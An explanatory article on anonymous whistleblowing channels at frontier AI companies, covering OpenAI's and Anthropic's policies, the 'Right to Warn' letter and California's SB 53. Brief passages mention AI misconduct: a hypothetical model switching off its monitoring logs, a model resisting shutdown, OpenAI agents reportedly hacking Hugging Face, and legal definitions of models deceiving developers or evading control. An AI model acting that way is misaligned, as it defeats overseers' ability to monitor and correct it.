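# Anonymous reporting channels for safety concerns inside frontier AI companies

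## What is an anonymous safety reporting channel, and why do AI lab employees want one?

An anonymous safety reporting channel lets someone inside a company report a danger without revealing their identity to the recipient. Companies in many industries run one, usually as a telephone hotline or a web form. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Since 2024, employees of these companies have asked for such channels because they see test results, security lapses and launch decisions before outsiders do, and they fear retaliation if they speak up. Retaliation here means any adverse treatment for raising a concern, from dismissal to exclusion from meetings.

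### The parts of a channel

A channel is defined by who may use it, what they may report, who receives the report and what the recipient must then do.

A reporting channel can be open to more than current employees. People who left recently, for example, often know as much as the colleagues who stayed. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), part of the nonprofit's grading of AI companies on safety, has a criterion that covers current, former and prospective employees, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and anyone who helps one of them report.

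A channel limited to lawbreaking would miss much of what worries AI staff. *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a Future of Life Institute survey of companies, lists matters that include pressure to suppress safety concerns, misleading statements to regulators or the public about what a model can do, and gaps between public claims and internal practice. The institute also asked companies whether they protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, without requiring them to be certain.

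A report may go to a manager, the legal department, a director or a regulator. Usually one person or team, the case manager, opens it first, sorts it and decides who sees it next. A bad choice of case manager can make the channel fail even if the rest of it is well designed. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, described two common failures in *Call on AI Companies: Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies* (2025): some reports go straight to managers involved in the misconduct, and others go to a human resources department that does not know how to handle them. Even a good recipient needs a duty to investigate and to respond by a deadline, or the report can be ignored.

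People often use "anonymous" and "confidential" interchangeably, but the two offer reporters different protection. The recipient of an anonymous report does not know who made it, while the recipient of a confidential report knows but promises to limit who else finds out. Even a recipient who intends to keep that promise may fail to, because the name can leak or a court can order its disclosure. A company can also label a web form "anonymous" while its server records which device sent each message. A channel is verifiably anonymous only if the reporter or an outsider can check the protection without relying on the company's word.

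Reports also differ in where they go. Internal reports can go as high as the company's board of directors. External reports go to an authority such as a regulator. Public disclosure usually goes through a journalist. Most people seem to start internally. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays awards for useful tips, and AIWI cites SEC figures showing that three quarters of award recipients had first tried to raise the matter within their organisation. Anonymous disclosure to the press is nonetheless common in AI. AIWI identified sixteen cases, over about a year to early 2026, in which insiders raised safety concerns anonymously through journalists. A journalist can publish a concern but cannot require a company to rerun a test or delay a launch.

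### OpenAI's exit agreements

The demand for a verifiably anonymous channel grew out of a dispute over a non-disparagement clause at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 after two years on the company's governance and safety teams, and OpenAI asked him to sign an agreement that included a promise not to criticise it. In a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8: The Right to Warn* (2024), Kokotajlo wrote that refusing would clearly cost him his vested equity, the stake he had already earned, within 60 days. He refused anyway. The equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets valued it at roughly $1.7 million to $2 million, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

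His refusal meant he could still criticise OpenAI, but he could not reveal what he had seen there because he had accepted confidentiality obligations when he joined.

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms in Vox. The agreement forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for life or to admit that the agreement existed, according to passages reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. The ban on criticism covered even opinions based on public facts. A former employee might break it by telling a friend that OpenAI's latest research paper was poor, according to an example from Piper quoted by Whistleblower Network News. The secrecy clause helps explain why so few people had heard of the terms, though AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed.

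OpenAI backed down within a week. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and wrote that he had not known about the provision on cancelling equity. Gizmodo then reported on leaked documents suggesting that he and other executives had signed papers containing it. On 23 May the company told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not. It also released most of them from the non-disparagement clause, keeping it only where the promise was mutual, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

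Dropping the clause did little to help current employees who were afraid of their managers. The clause also did lasting damage to trust, because anyone who had just learned that the company tied earned pay to silence had reason to doubt its assurance that a hotline kept no records.

In another account from the same period, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had fired, said in a podcast interview that he had written a memo about weak protection against espionage and shared it with the board after a major security incident. He said that human resources gave him an official warning for sharing it, and that he later heard the memo was why he was fired rather than warned again. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking. Mowshowitz, who summarised the interview, cautioned that it gave only Aschenbrenner's side.

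Some employees expect retaliation that is milder than dismissal and harder to prove. One insider told AIWI that using official channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduced, Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who went on to the evaluation group METR, said that AI companies have informal powers over critics, such as becoming less keen to collaborate, enforcing confidentiality rules more strictly, or making life harder for a critic's colleagues. A legal ban on retaliation offers weak protection against such treatment because the motive is easy to dispute. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes a dispute over motive that was still unresolved in autumn 2026, in which three dismissed OpenAI safety employees blamed their outspokenness and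 the company blamed mishandled information. Anonymity protects employees before any retaliation occurs, by leaving a hostile manager unsure whom to punish.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven signed by name: Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The other six signed anonymously, including all four signatories who still worked at OpenAI.

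The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. The company will "facilitate a verifiably anonymous process for current and former employees", who can use it "to raise risk-related concerns to the company's board, to regulators", and also "to an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise".
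3. The company will support a culture of open criticism and let staff take concerns to those same recipients or to the public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. The company will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In the fourth principle, the signatories accept that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should try it first. Until then, they want employees to remain free to go public. A company that creates such a process therefore gets to hear concerns before they become public.

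The signatories called ordinary whistleblower protections "insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the AI risks that worried them were not yet regulated. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) made the same point about California's general whistleblower statute, which they considered the most important existing protection for people at frontier AI companies. The statute covers only reports of violations of law, though these can be made internally or to a government agency, according to LawAI, the legal research institute that published the article.

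Bullock and Arnold illustrated the gap in legal protection with a hypothetical. An internal test shows that a company's new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks after some jailbreaking (prompting designed to bypass its safeguards). Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to evade, and publicly misrepresents the test results. After a disaster, a prosecutor might find a charge that would hold up in court, but beforehand it is "highly uncertain" whether the company has broken the law. An employee fired for confidentially reporting the results to a government agency might have no legal recourse.

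The law has changed a little since then. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects some warnings about dangers that break no law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the law's threshold at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. They also pointed out that the United States has no single federal whistleblower law and that most states, though not New York, protect only reports of illegality. An American AI employee worried about a serious but lawful danger below California's threshold is in much the same position as the signatories described.

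### Saunders's reading of the second principle

The letter contains no design for the channel, but Saunders proposed part of one in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He defined a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it in future, so a person could report one without identifying a broken law. He also thought the process should work for an employee who does not trust the company to handle the matter on its own.

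Saunders's example of a good channel is at an imaginary firm, AICorp, where an anonymous report goes to several people at once. The recipients are every board member, an employee of a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission if the concern falls within its remit, and a technically trained employee of a government body that has expertise but no regulatory power. Saunders wanted someone without a conflict of interest to evaluate the concern. Simultaneous delivery helps ensure this, because a board that received the report first could decide whether anyone else saw it.

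The expert body would have to keep company secrets, and the company should not be able to reward it for downplaying problems. Saunders wrote that the body would ideally have enough standing to announce, without giving details, that it had received several confidential concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly on some issue.

His bad example is a phone line to one director, who can identify the caller and keep an embarrassing concern quiet. A company could truthfully advertise that line as a direct route to its board.

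Saunders also gave a hypothetical example of a channel failing. AICorp's policy gives the company 30 days to say how it will address a concern, though the letter itself sets no deadline. An employee named Eve reports a concern anonymously and hears nothing in that time. She then talks to a reporter, sharing as little confidential information as she can. Saunders said it would be abuse for Eve to skip the channel and post a rant containing intellectual property, or for someone to submit trade secrets unrelated to any concern through the reporting form, hoping they would leak. Neither he nor the letter's signatories explained how anyone would verify the anonymity.

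Critics mostly objected to the fourth principle. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that some form of whistleblower protection was necessary, but thought the letter would in effect let safety staff disclose confidential material whenever they judged it right. He predicted that product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had included her in launch discussions knowing she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Mowshowitz, who collected the exchange, thought the first three principles should be uncontroversial but the fourth went too far. Achiam's worry about meetings also applies to anonymous channels. A manager who knows that someone on the safety team has reported a launch, but not who, may start excluding the whole team.

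### Three aims in conflict

A hypothetical case shows why a good channel is hard to build. An engineer is on a team of six that tests a new model before release. In one test, the model switches off the logging that its operators use to monitor it. The company then publishes its release report, the public account of its safety testing, without that result. The engineer believes somebody left it out to protect the launch date. She may be right, but a colleague may instead have found a fault in the test and withdrawn the result without telling her.

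Suppose an employee wants to report a result anonymously, but only six people knew of it. Her anonymity set, the group of people who could have made the report as far as an observer can tell, has at most six members. Each detail she adds may shrink it further.

The directors who receive her report need to know that the sender works for the company and that the test took place. The best evidence is the log of the test run, but the company's systems may well record who has opened it, so sharing it could identify her. Readers of the "Right to Warn" letter faced a mild form of this problem, since they could not check the six anonymous signatories themselves and had to rely on the seven who gave their names. AIWI faced it too, in an anonymous survey of AI lab staff. The survey page promises "no metadata collection", but it lists monitoring "metadata on survey completion" among its methods for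 screening out impostors, along with questions that only an insider should be able to answer.

The channel also has to provide accountability, which can conflict with anonymity. Somebody at the company has to take responsibility for the report and what happens next. The person who wrote the release report deserves to hear the accusation and reply to it, so he needs to know which test and which run it concerns. Those details may tell him which of the six reported him. If the engineer sent an unsigned letter with no return address, nobody can ask her whether she knew about the fault in the test, or hold her to account if she made the accusation up.

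She could avoid much of this by reporting confidentially. One director would learn her name, confirm her job and ask her questions. Her safety would depend on that director's discretion, as it would with the phone line Saunders gives as a bad example.

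## Which reporting channels do frontier AI companies have now?

OpenAI and Anthropic each run a channel for anonymous reports about AI safety and have published rules for it. At both companies, a staff member normally receives a report and looks into it before any director does. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had published only fragments of their whistleblowing policies, or none of them, at the end of 2025.

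### OpenAI's Integrity Line

OpenAI's staff have had an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, since April 2024. OpenAI (2026) said when it announced its revised Raising Concerns Policy that the hotline takes reports around the clock. The hotline was already running when the "Right to Warn" letter appeared, but it had evidently not resolved the concerns of the OpenAI employees who signed anonymously.

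The policy has grown from three pages in its first public version, from October 2024, to thirteen in the current one, dated 12 January 2026. It applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. Former employees appear only in an appendix for the European Union, where the law requires wider coverage. The ban on retaliation covers "anyone who raises concerns in good faith", which may help someone who has left, but it falls short of the process for former employees that the letter's signatories wanted.

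A reporter can speak or write to OpenAI's Integrity Line. In the policy, OpenAI (2026) tells anonymous reporters that "we have no way to access the metadata to determine your identity". This metadata would include, for example, the time of a message and the device that sent it. The line also works as an anonymous mailbox, a page where reporters can exchange messages with OpenAI's Compliance team without being named. The team, which manages the line, can ask for more information or propose a meeting, and the reporter may refuse.

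The assurance is about what OpenAI itself can see. The reporting page is on a domain other than OpenAI's, and the policy doesn't cover what that domain's operator records or give employees a way to test the claim. Hiding metadata also wouldn't fully protect someone like the engineer on the team of six, because her report would point to her team whatever device she used.

Employees who gather evidence for a report also risk being accused of misconduct. OpenAI's examples of misconduct include "exfiltration of internal information" and, except where the law protects it, taking documents outside its IT system. An engineer who copied the test log to a home computer to attach it to her report could be accused under the same policy she was relying on. She would be safer describing where the log is and letting an investigator retrieve it, if she trusts the investigator to look.

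### Two procedures for two kinds of report

OpenAI sorts reports into "Misconduct" and "AI Safety Concerns", and promises considerably more to people who report misconduct.

Misconduct means a breach of law or company policy, or a workplace health and safety risk. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to an investigation team, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or Security Legal. The investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and tries to establish whether anyone broke a law or a policy. The investigator discusses the findings with colleagues in departments such as human resources, then agrees on the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager". The person who made the report should get an update within 30 days of making it unless there are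 extenuating circumstances. In cases of retaliation, harassment or discrimination, OpenAI may also check on that person 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

OpenAI defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith worry that its technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Its examples include inadequate safeguards against a known misuse, gaps in red-teaming (testing in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave) and new risks from a model's growing abilities. The concern doesn't have to involve breaking the law, which addresses one complaint in the "Right to Warn" letter. The person reporting it must reasonably believe that it requires more attention.

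Compliance reviews the concern with subject matter experts to determine whether "the right decision makers" have made the decision, or are making it, with sufficient information. It may conclude that suitable people are already handling the matter as a business or policy decision, and take it no further. Or it may escalate the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that advises on severe risks), or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

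OpenAI states that this process "is not considered a formal investigation in nature". The reporter will hear when the review has finished, but the two-day and 30-day targets appear only in the procedure for misconduct. The nonprofit AIWI listed those targets among the policy's three major improvements in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) but did not mention this restriction.

There is a reasonable case for a lighter process. Competent people often disagree about whether a safeguard is strong enough, and a workplace investigator has no special skill in judging that. OpenAI calls evaluating such concerns a "high context endeavor" and says they are often best raised in ordinary research and launch discussions. But some safety concerns depend on plain facts, such as whether a test took place and who removed its result from a report, which an investigator can establish by reading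 logs and interviewing people.

The engineer's case could count as either an AI safety concern or misconduct. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its published rules for managing severe risks, as an example of an AI safety concern, and intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct. The engineer suspects somebody left the result out on purpose, but she cannot prove it. If she writes that the release report is missing an important result, she may get a review of whether the right people approved it. If she writes that someone deliberately broke a safety policy, and has reasonable grounds to think so, she has a better claim to an investigation with a deadline. An anonymous employee drafting a report without a lawyer might easily miss this difference.

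Neither procedure guarantees that a director will read an employee's report. OpenAI "may" notify the board's Audit Committee of misconduct, depending on how serious it is, and Compliance may send a safety concern to the Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate". The policy gives employees no direct route to either committee. It only partly meets Saunders's ideal, since it offers several possible recipients but lets Compliance decide where a safety concern goes next instead of delivering the report to all of them.

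### What AIWI made of the policy

AIWI had reviewed the 2024 version with specialists, including Wim Vandekerckhove, a professor of business ethics who convened the work on the international standard for internal whistleblowing systems. It sent OpenAI thirteen recommendations. In January 2026 it judged that the new policy wholly or partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before the recommendations arrived, so the score does not show that AIWI's advice caused the changes.

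Besides the deadlines, AIWI welcomed the separate category for AI safety and the larger role for Compliance. Under the old policy, the Legal team controlled much of the process, and a company's lawyers have a duty to protect the company. But AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is from Legal, human resources and the executives, because OpenAI has not described how Compliance is governed.

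AIWI also found no appeal process for a reporter who disagrees with the outcome, and no separate process for allegations against senior leaders. OpenAI does not say whether its promise against retaliation is legally binding where no statute already applies. It also does not rule out using attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers secret, to withhold records of how it handled a report. These records could be important evidence for an employee suing over retaliation. The promise to get a reporter's consent before revealing her identity appears only in the EU appendix, and it does not cover disclosures required by law.

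Some of these protections may exist in practice. AIWI called its assessment preliminary and based it on the document. The document shows what employees can know before they report, but little about how OpenAI treats them afterwards. AIWI advised insiders at any AI company to consult an independent lawyer before escalating a high-stakes concern.

### Ordinary channels at OpenAI in autumn 2026

OpenAI prefers to hear safety concerns in ordinary conversation rather than through the Integrity Line, so it matters whether concerns raised that way lead to action. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Business Standard, September 2026) described emails in which staff worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The emails suggest that some employees who were willing to be identified still struggled to get action, but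 they aren't evidence about the hotline because they were sent between colleagues.

Days later OpenAI dismissed the safety employees Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They responded with an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Compliance can escalate safety concerns to two of these bodies. The dismissed employees wrote that until the previous week staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", and that the company's handling of the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

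According to NPR, OpenAI says the three broke rules on sensitive information more than once. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, which the company shared with NPR, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". Two of the three said managers had objected to how they communicated with outside safety organisations. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for its inquiry into a hack of the software company Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents. Wang said the company's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had earlier needed access to that inbox for her work.

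OpenAI tells staff in its written policy that they are always free to report to an "outside authority" without notifying the company first. Its examples are regulators, law enforcement, legislators and other government bodies. The list doesn't include expert nonprofits such as METR, so the policy doesn't provide for reports to an independent expert organisation, which the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted. OpenAI also still forbids current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

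### Anthropic's channel for breaches of its scaling policy

Anthropic's published channel lets staff anonymously report suspected noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The RSP contains the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models.

Anthropic made its reporting policy public in December 2025. According to AIWI, reports went through a tool from NAVEX, a hotline vendor, to the Responsible Scaling Officer. This executive, then Jared Kaplan, was in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Reports about the officer's behaviour went to Anthropic's president instead. The policy was written for employees and board members, but it also seemed to cover research partners and organisations that evaluate models.

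An Anthropic employee had earlier said that the reporting page was open to the public internet, so people could use it from a personal device or after leaving the company, and that reporters received a random password after submitting a report and any documents. They could use the password to log back in and read and send messages. The employee acknowledged that when only one person could have written a report, Anthropic could do little beyond promising not to retaliate.

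AIWI praised Anthropic as the first frontier company to publish such a policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. Anthropic may have felt some regulatory pressure, however, since California had enacted SB 53 about three months earlier. AIWI also noted that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to have publicly promised to check compliance with its reporting policy through continuing monitoring and internal and external reviews. Anthropic did not specify what it would measure.

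Anthropic's revised policy took effect internally in February 2026, and the company published it on 24 March. The revision added reporting channels, aligned the policy with a completely rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and let employees inquire informally about possible violations. An employee who is unsure whether a missing test result breaks a rule could therefore ask before accusing anyone, though asking informally may reveal her identity.

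Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains the commitments that connect the channel to the board. Under version 3.4, from July 2026, staff may report anonymously or by name and must have more than one choice of recipient, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. Under the December arrangement, reports went to the officer unless they concerned his own conduct, so an employee who only doubts his judgement now has a clearer alternative.

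Anthropic promises to investigate every report promptly, correct any problem it substantiates, and keep a record of the report and its findings. The board receives quarterly updates on reports of potential noncompliance, including those the company could not substantiate. If Anthropic finds that a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly and may also tell the public.

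These commitments go further than OpenAI's in that Anthropic's directors should hear about each report of noncompliance within about three months. An OpenAI director may never learn of a safety concern if Compliance decides not to escalate it. However, the RSP does not specify whether Anthropic's directors receive the reports themselves or only a summary by the people who handled them. Three months is also a long time if the concern is about a model due for release next week. The directors would then get prompt notice only if the company first decided that the report was true and the risk material.

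The choice of recipients is also a weakness, because a concern may go to someone responsible for the decision it questions. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which describes the dangers of its models and the evidence for them, including test results. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether its assessment is adequate and give it final approval. If the engineer worked at Anthropic and found her result missing from a Risk Report, she could report the omission to the officer, but the officer would be one of the two people who had approved the document. The officer also makes judgement calls on what the RSP means.

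If her complaint is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the board. Whether this provides an independent check depends on which member receives it. In the earlier process that the Anthropic employee described, the director designated for such reports was Daniela Amodei, who is the company's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Version 3.4 does not require the director to be independent of management, and it has no equivalent rule for reports about the chief executive.

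Some of Anthropic's other commitments make reporting easier. It shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, partly so that they can object if the public version leaves out something important. An employee who objects is then one of at least 200 people who could have done so, rather than one of six. This does not help the engineer if the result was never in the unredacted version. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns in public, and not to keep the existence of any such clause secret. About once a year, an outside reviewer is to assess whether the company followed the RSP's main procedures.

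### What falls outside Anthropic's channel

An employee can believe that Anthropic is doing something dangerous even though it is following the RSP. She might think that the rules are too weak or that they omit a risk, and neither of these is noncompliance.

Anthropic lists three channels for safety concerns on its transparency page: an emergency system for incidents in which somebody may be using its services to cause harm, a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements, and an anonymous channel "specifically for reporting potential violations" of its commitments under the RSP. Anthropic says all three have confidentiality protections, but it describes only the third as anonymous.

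The limit matters more since Anthropic split its safety rules between two documents. In December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. That framework covers cyber offence and harmful manipulation, among other risks. The thresholds in the RSP cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. A concern about a model's hacking abilities could therefore involve a breach of the framework but not of the RSP. Anthropic's public description does not make clear which anonymous channel, if any, would accept such a concern. The company told AIWI that other policies handle violations of law and other misconduct, but it had not published those policies as of December 2025.

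OpenAI's single line for all concerns is simpler to use because an employee does not need to know which document covers a danger before reporting it, although the classification affects what happens afterwards. Anthropic's channel is narrower, but someone using it can point to a written commitment and ask whether the company kept it. That question is easier to answer than whether a model is safe, and Anthropic promises to investigate it.

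### The Publish Your Policies campaign

Employees at the other companies may have good internal channels, but outsiders have had little means of judging them. In July 2025 AIWI launched a campaign, Publish Your Policies, to change this. More than 35 signatories joined, including former AI company employees, legal experts and academics. In the campaign's open call, AIWI's *AI Companies*, the group rates companies on three levels of transparency:

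- Level 0 is minimal disclosure. The company states that it has a policy, perhaps with a generic promise against retaliation and a contact address.
- Level 1 is policy transparency. The company publishes the policy itself, including who and what it covers, how investigations work, how long they take and who is responsible.
- Level 2 is transparency about effectiveness. The company publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, the share that were anonymous, complaints of retaliation and how many reporters later left.

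AIWI's original table put OpenAI at Level 1 and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral at Level 0. Anthropic raised its rating by publishing its policy in December 2025, which left four of the six companies without a published policy. None had reached Level 2. AIWI did not include Microsoft in the comparison.

The levels measure disclosure, so a company could publish a bad policy and score well. AIWI also applies them loosely. Its description of Level 1 includes appeal procedures, guarantees of independence and a clear statement that the policy creates enforceable rights. AIWI rated OpenAI at Level 1 even though it found all three missing or unclear in OpenAI's policy.

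The Future of Life Institute had reached a similar view of the industry in its AI Safety Index, which grades companies. According to AIWI, the institute found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral had not published their policies at the time, which made a neutral assessment very hard. The institute called on companies to publish them. Its survey of companies can provide some of the missing information, but a company's answers are weaker evidence than the policy itself, because outsiders cannot check them against an unpublished policy.

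Outside evidence about Google is limited. AIWI cites an evaluation of whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands, in which Google ranked among the bottom three. The investment firm Trillium Asset Management has also pressed Google to have its whistleblowing policies reviewed. Both are weak evidence about Google DeepMind, whose staff may use different procedures.

Publishing whistleblowing policies would also help employees who are considering a report. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and found that many did not know about their company's internal reporting system or did not understand it. One survey respondent wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". According to a former insider, managers would automatically learn if an employee had taken whistleblowing training. An employee who can read the policy on a public website does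 not have to reveal an interest in reporting before deciding whether to report.

In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, cited by AIWI, 54% published statistics about whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports, though companies sometimes treat such figures as too sensitive to release. Anthropic informally gave METR some information about the use of its reporting channel during a review of the RSP. Regular public figures would let employees see whether colleagues use the anonymous option and whether the company ever substantiates a report. A small company would have to publish them carefully, since an entry such as "one anonymous report this quarter, about model testing" could help a manager guess who made the report.

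### The published channels compared

The table sets out the two companies' written commitments, with OpenAI's two procedures shown separately.

| | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concern | Anthropic: RSP noncompliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in force | Policy of January 2026 | Policy of January 2026 | Reporting policy of February 2026; RSP 3.4 of July 2026 |
| What staff can report | Breaches of law or company policy; workplace safety risks | Possible harm from OpenAI's technology, with no breach required | Suspected breaches of the RSP |
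| Anonymous option | Integrity Line, with two-way messages | Integrity Line, with two-way messages | Yes; staff may also report by name |
| Who receives the report | Compliance, for reports through the Integrity Line | Compliance, for reports through the Integrity Line | A choice that includes the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not report to that officer |
| What the company does | Investigates, if the report is specific enough | Reviews whether the right people decided with enough information; no formal investigation | Investigates promptly and records its findings |
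| Deadlines | Aims to acknowledge in 2 business days; update within 30 days | None stated; tells the reporter when the review ends | No number of days stated in the RSP |
| Path to the board | May notify the Audit Committee | May escalate to the Safety and Security Committee | Quarterly updates; prompt notice of substantiated reports of material risk; a director among the recipients if the report concerns the officer |

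## What does the law require of a company's internal channel?

California requires the largest AI developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic dangers. The European Union requires far more employers to have internal channels, but lets each member state decide whether those channels must accept anonymous reports. No US federal law requires an AI company to run a channel for safety concerns.

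### California's anonymous channel

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to provide "a reasonable internal process" through which a covered employee may report anonymously. The requirement is in section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code, quoted here from the copy in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025).

The process must accept reports of a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and reports that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules. Those rules require a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. They also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

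SB 53 requires the company to give anyone who reports a concern a monthly update on the status of its investigation and what it has done in response. To update someone it cannot identify, the company in practice needs something like an anonymous mailbox. The law sets no deadline for finishing the investigation.

The company must share "the disclosures and responses" with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. On a plain reading, directors should get the reports themselves and the company's answers, though a company might argue that a summary is enough. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counts this requirement among the law's strengths, because it lets the board oversee both the channel and the concerns raised through it.

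If a covered employee alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the duty to share the report does not apply to that person. This exception does not forbid the company from showing them the report anyway. It also does not cover an executive who approved the decision in question but whom the reporter has not accused.

SB 53 does not define "reasonable", so, as LawAI noted, a company could put the channel under its own lawyers or under an executive who might become the subject of a report. The law also does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify who sent an anonymous report, and it sets no technical standard for anonymity. It does not require anyone to inspect the channel before employees start using it.

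### Which companies must provide one

The duty applies only to large frontier developers, which are those that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The operations count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can exceed 10^26 by continuing to train an existing model.

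As of 26 January 2026, LawAI knew from public information of two frontier developers, xAI and OpenAI, and considered only OpenAI large. That list was probably too short even then, because companies seldom publish how much computing power they use. The companies' own compliance documents are more up to date. SB 53 requires only large developers to publish a safety framework. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the one the law requires, and Anthropic published its *Frontier Compliance Framework* for the same purpose. Both companies therefore appear to accept that the internal-channel duty applies to them.

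Google DeepMind and Meta easily pass the revenue test, since a developer's revenue includes that of its affiliates. Whether they count as large frontier developers therefore depends on the size of their training runs. SB 53 creates no public register of large frontier developers, so an employee at another company may have to rely on the employer to say whether the duty applies.

### Which employees may use it

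SB 53 guarantees the channel only to covered employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone, and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that causes injury or property loss. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

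It is still unclear which employees are covered, and a court may have to decide. LawAI thought a broad reading could include anyone responsible for information security, while a narrow one might include only the safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. Companies must tell covered employees about their rights, either by keeping a notice on display or by sending each of them a written notice every year. An employee who has received and acknowledged an individual notice would have useful evidence that the company considered her covered.

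SB 53 does not cover contractors, even though AI companies often hire them for red-teaming and safety evaluations. LawAI suggested that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, pointed out that the law also excludes consultants and external auditors. An outside evaluator could run the same test as the engineer on the team of six and see the same result, but would have no right under SB 53 to use the company's anonymous channel.

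Other employees have some protection under California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of law, now including SB 53, to a colleague with authority to investigate it. LawAI therefore concluded that all employees should be protected when they report a breach through the anonymous channel, but it was unsure whether companies would give them all access.

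### How large a danger must be

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
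- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information already public in much the same form, and risks from lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

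The numerical thresholds are hard to apply to a danger that has not yet caused harm. A safety researcher may have good evidence that a model resists shutdown but be unable to estimate how many people that could injure. LawAI observed that a risk of 49 deaths would seem to fall short of the thresholds, and so might a risk of hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents. It also read the definition as excluding a cyberattack of any size that a human directs the model to carry out.

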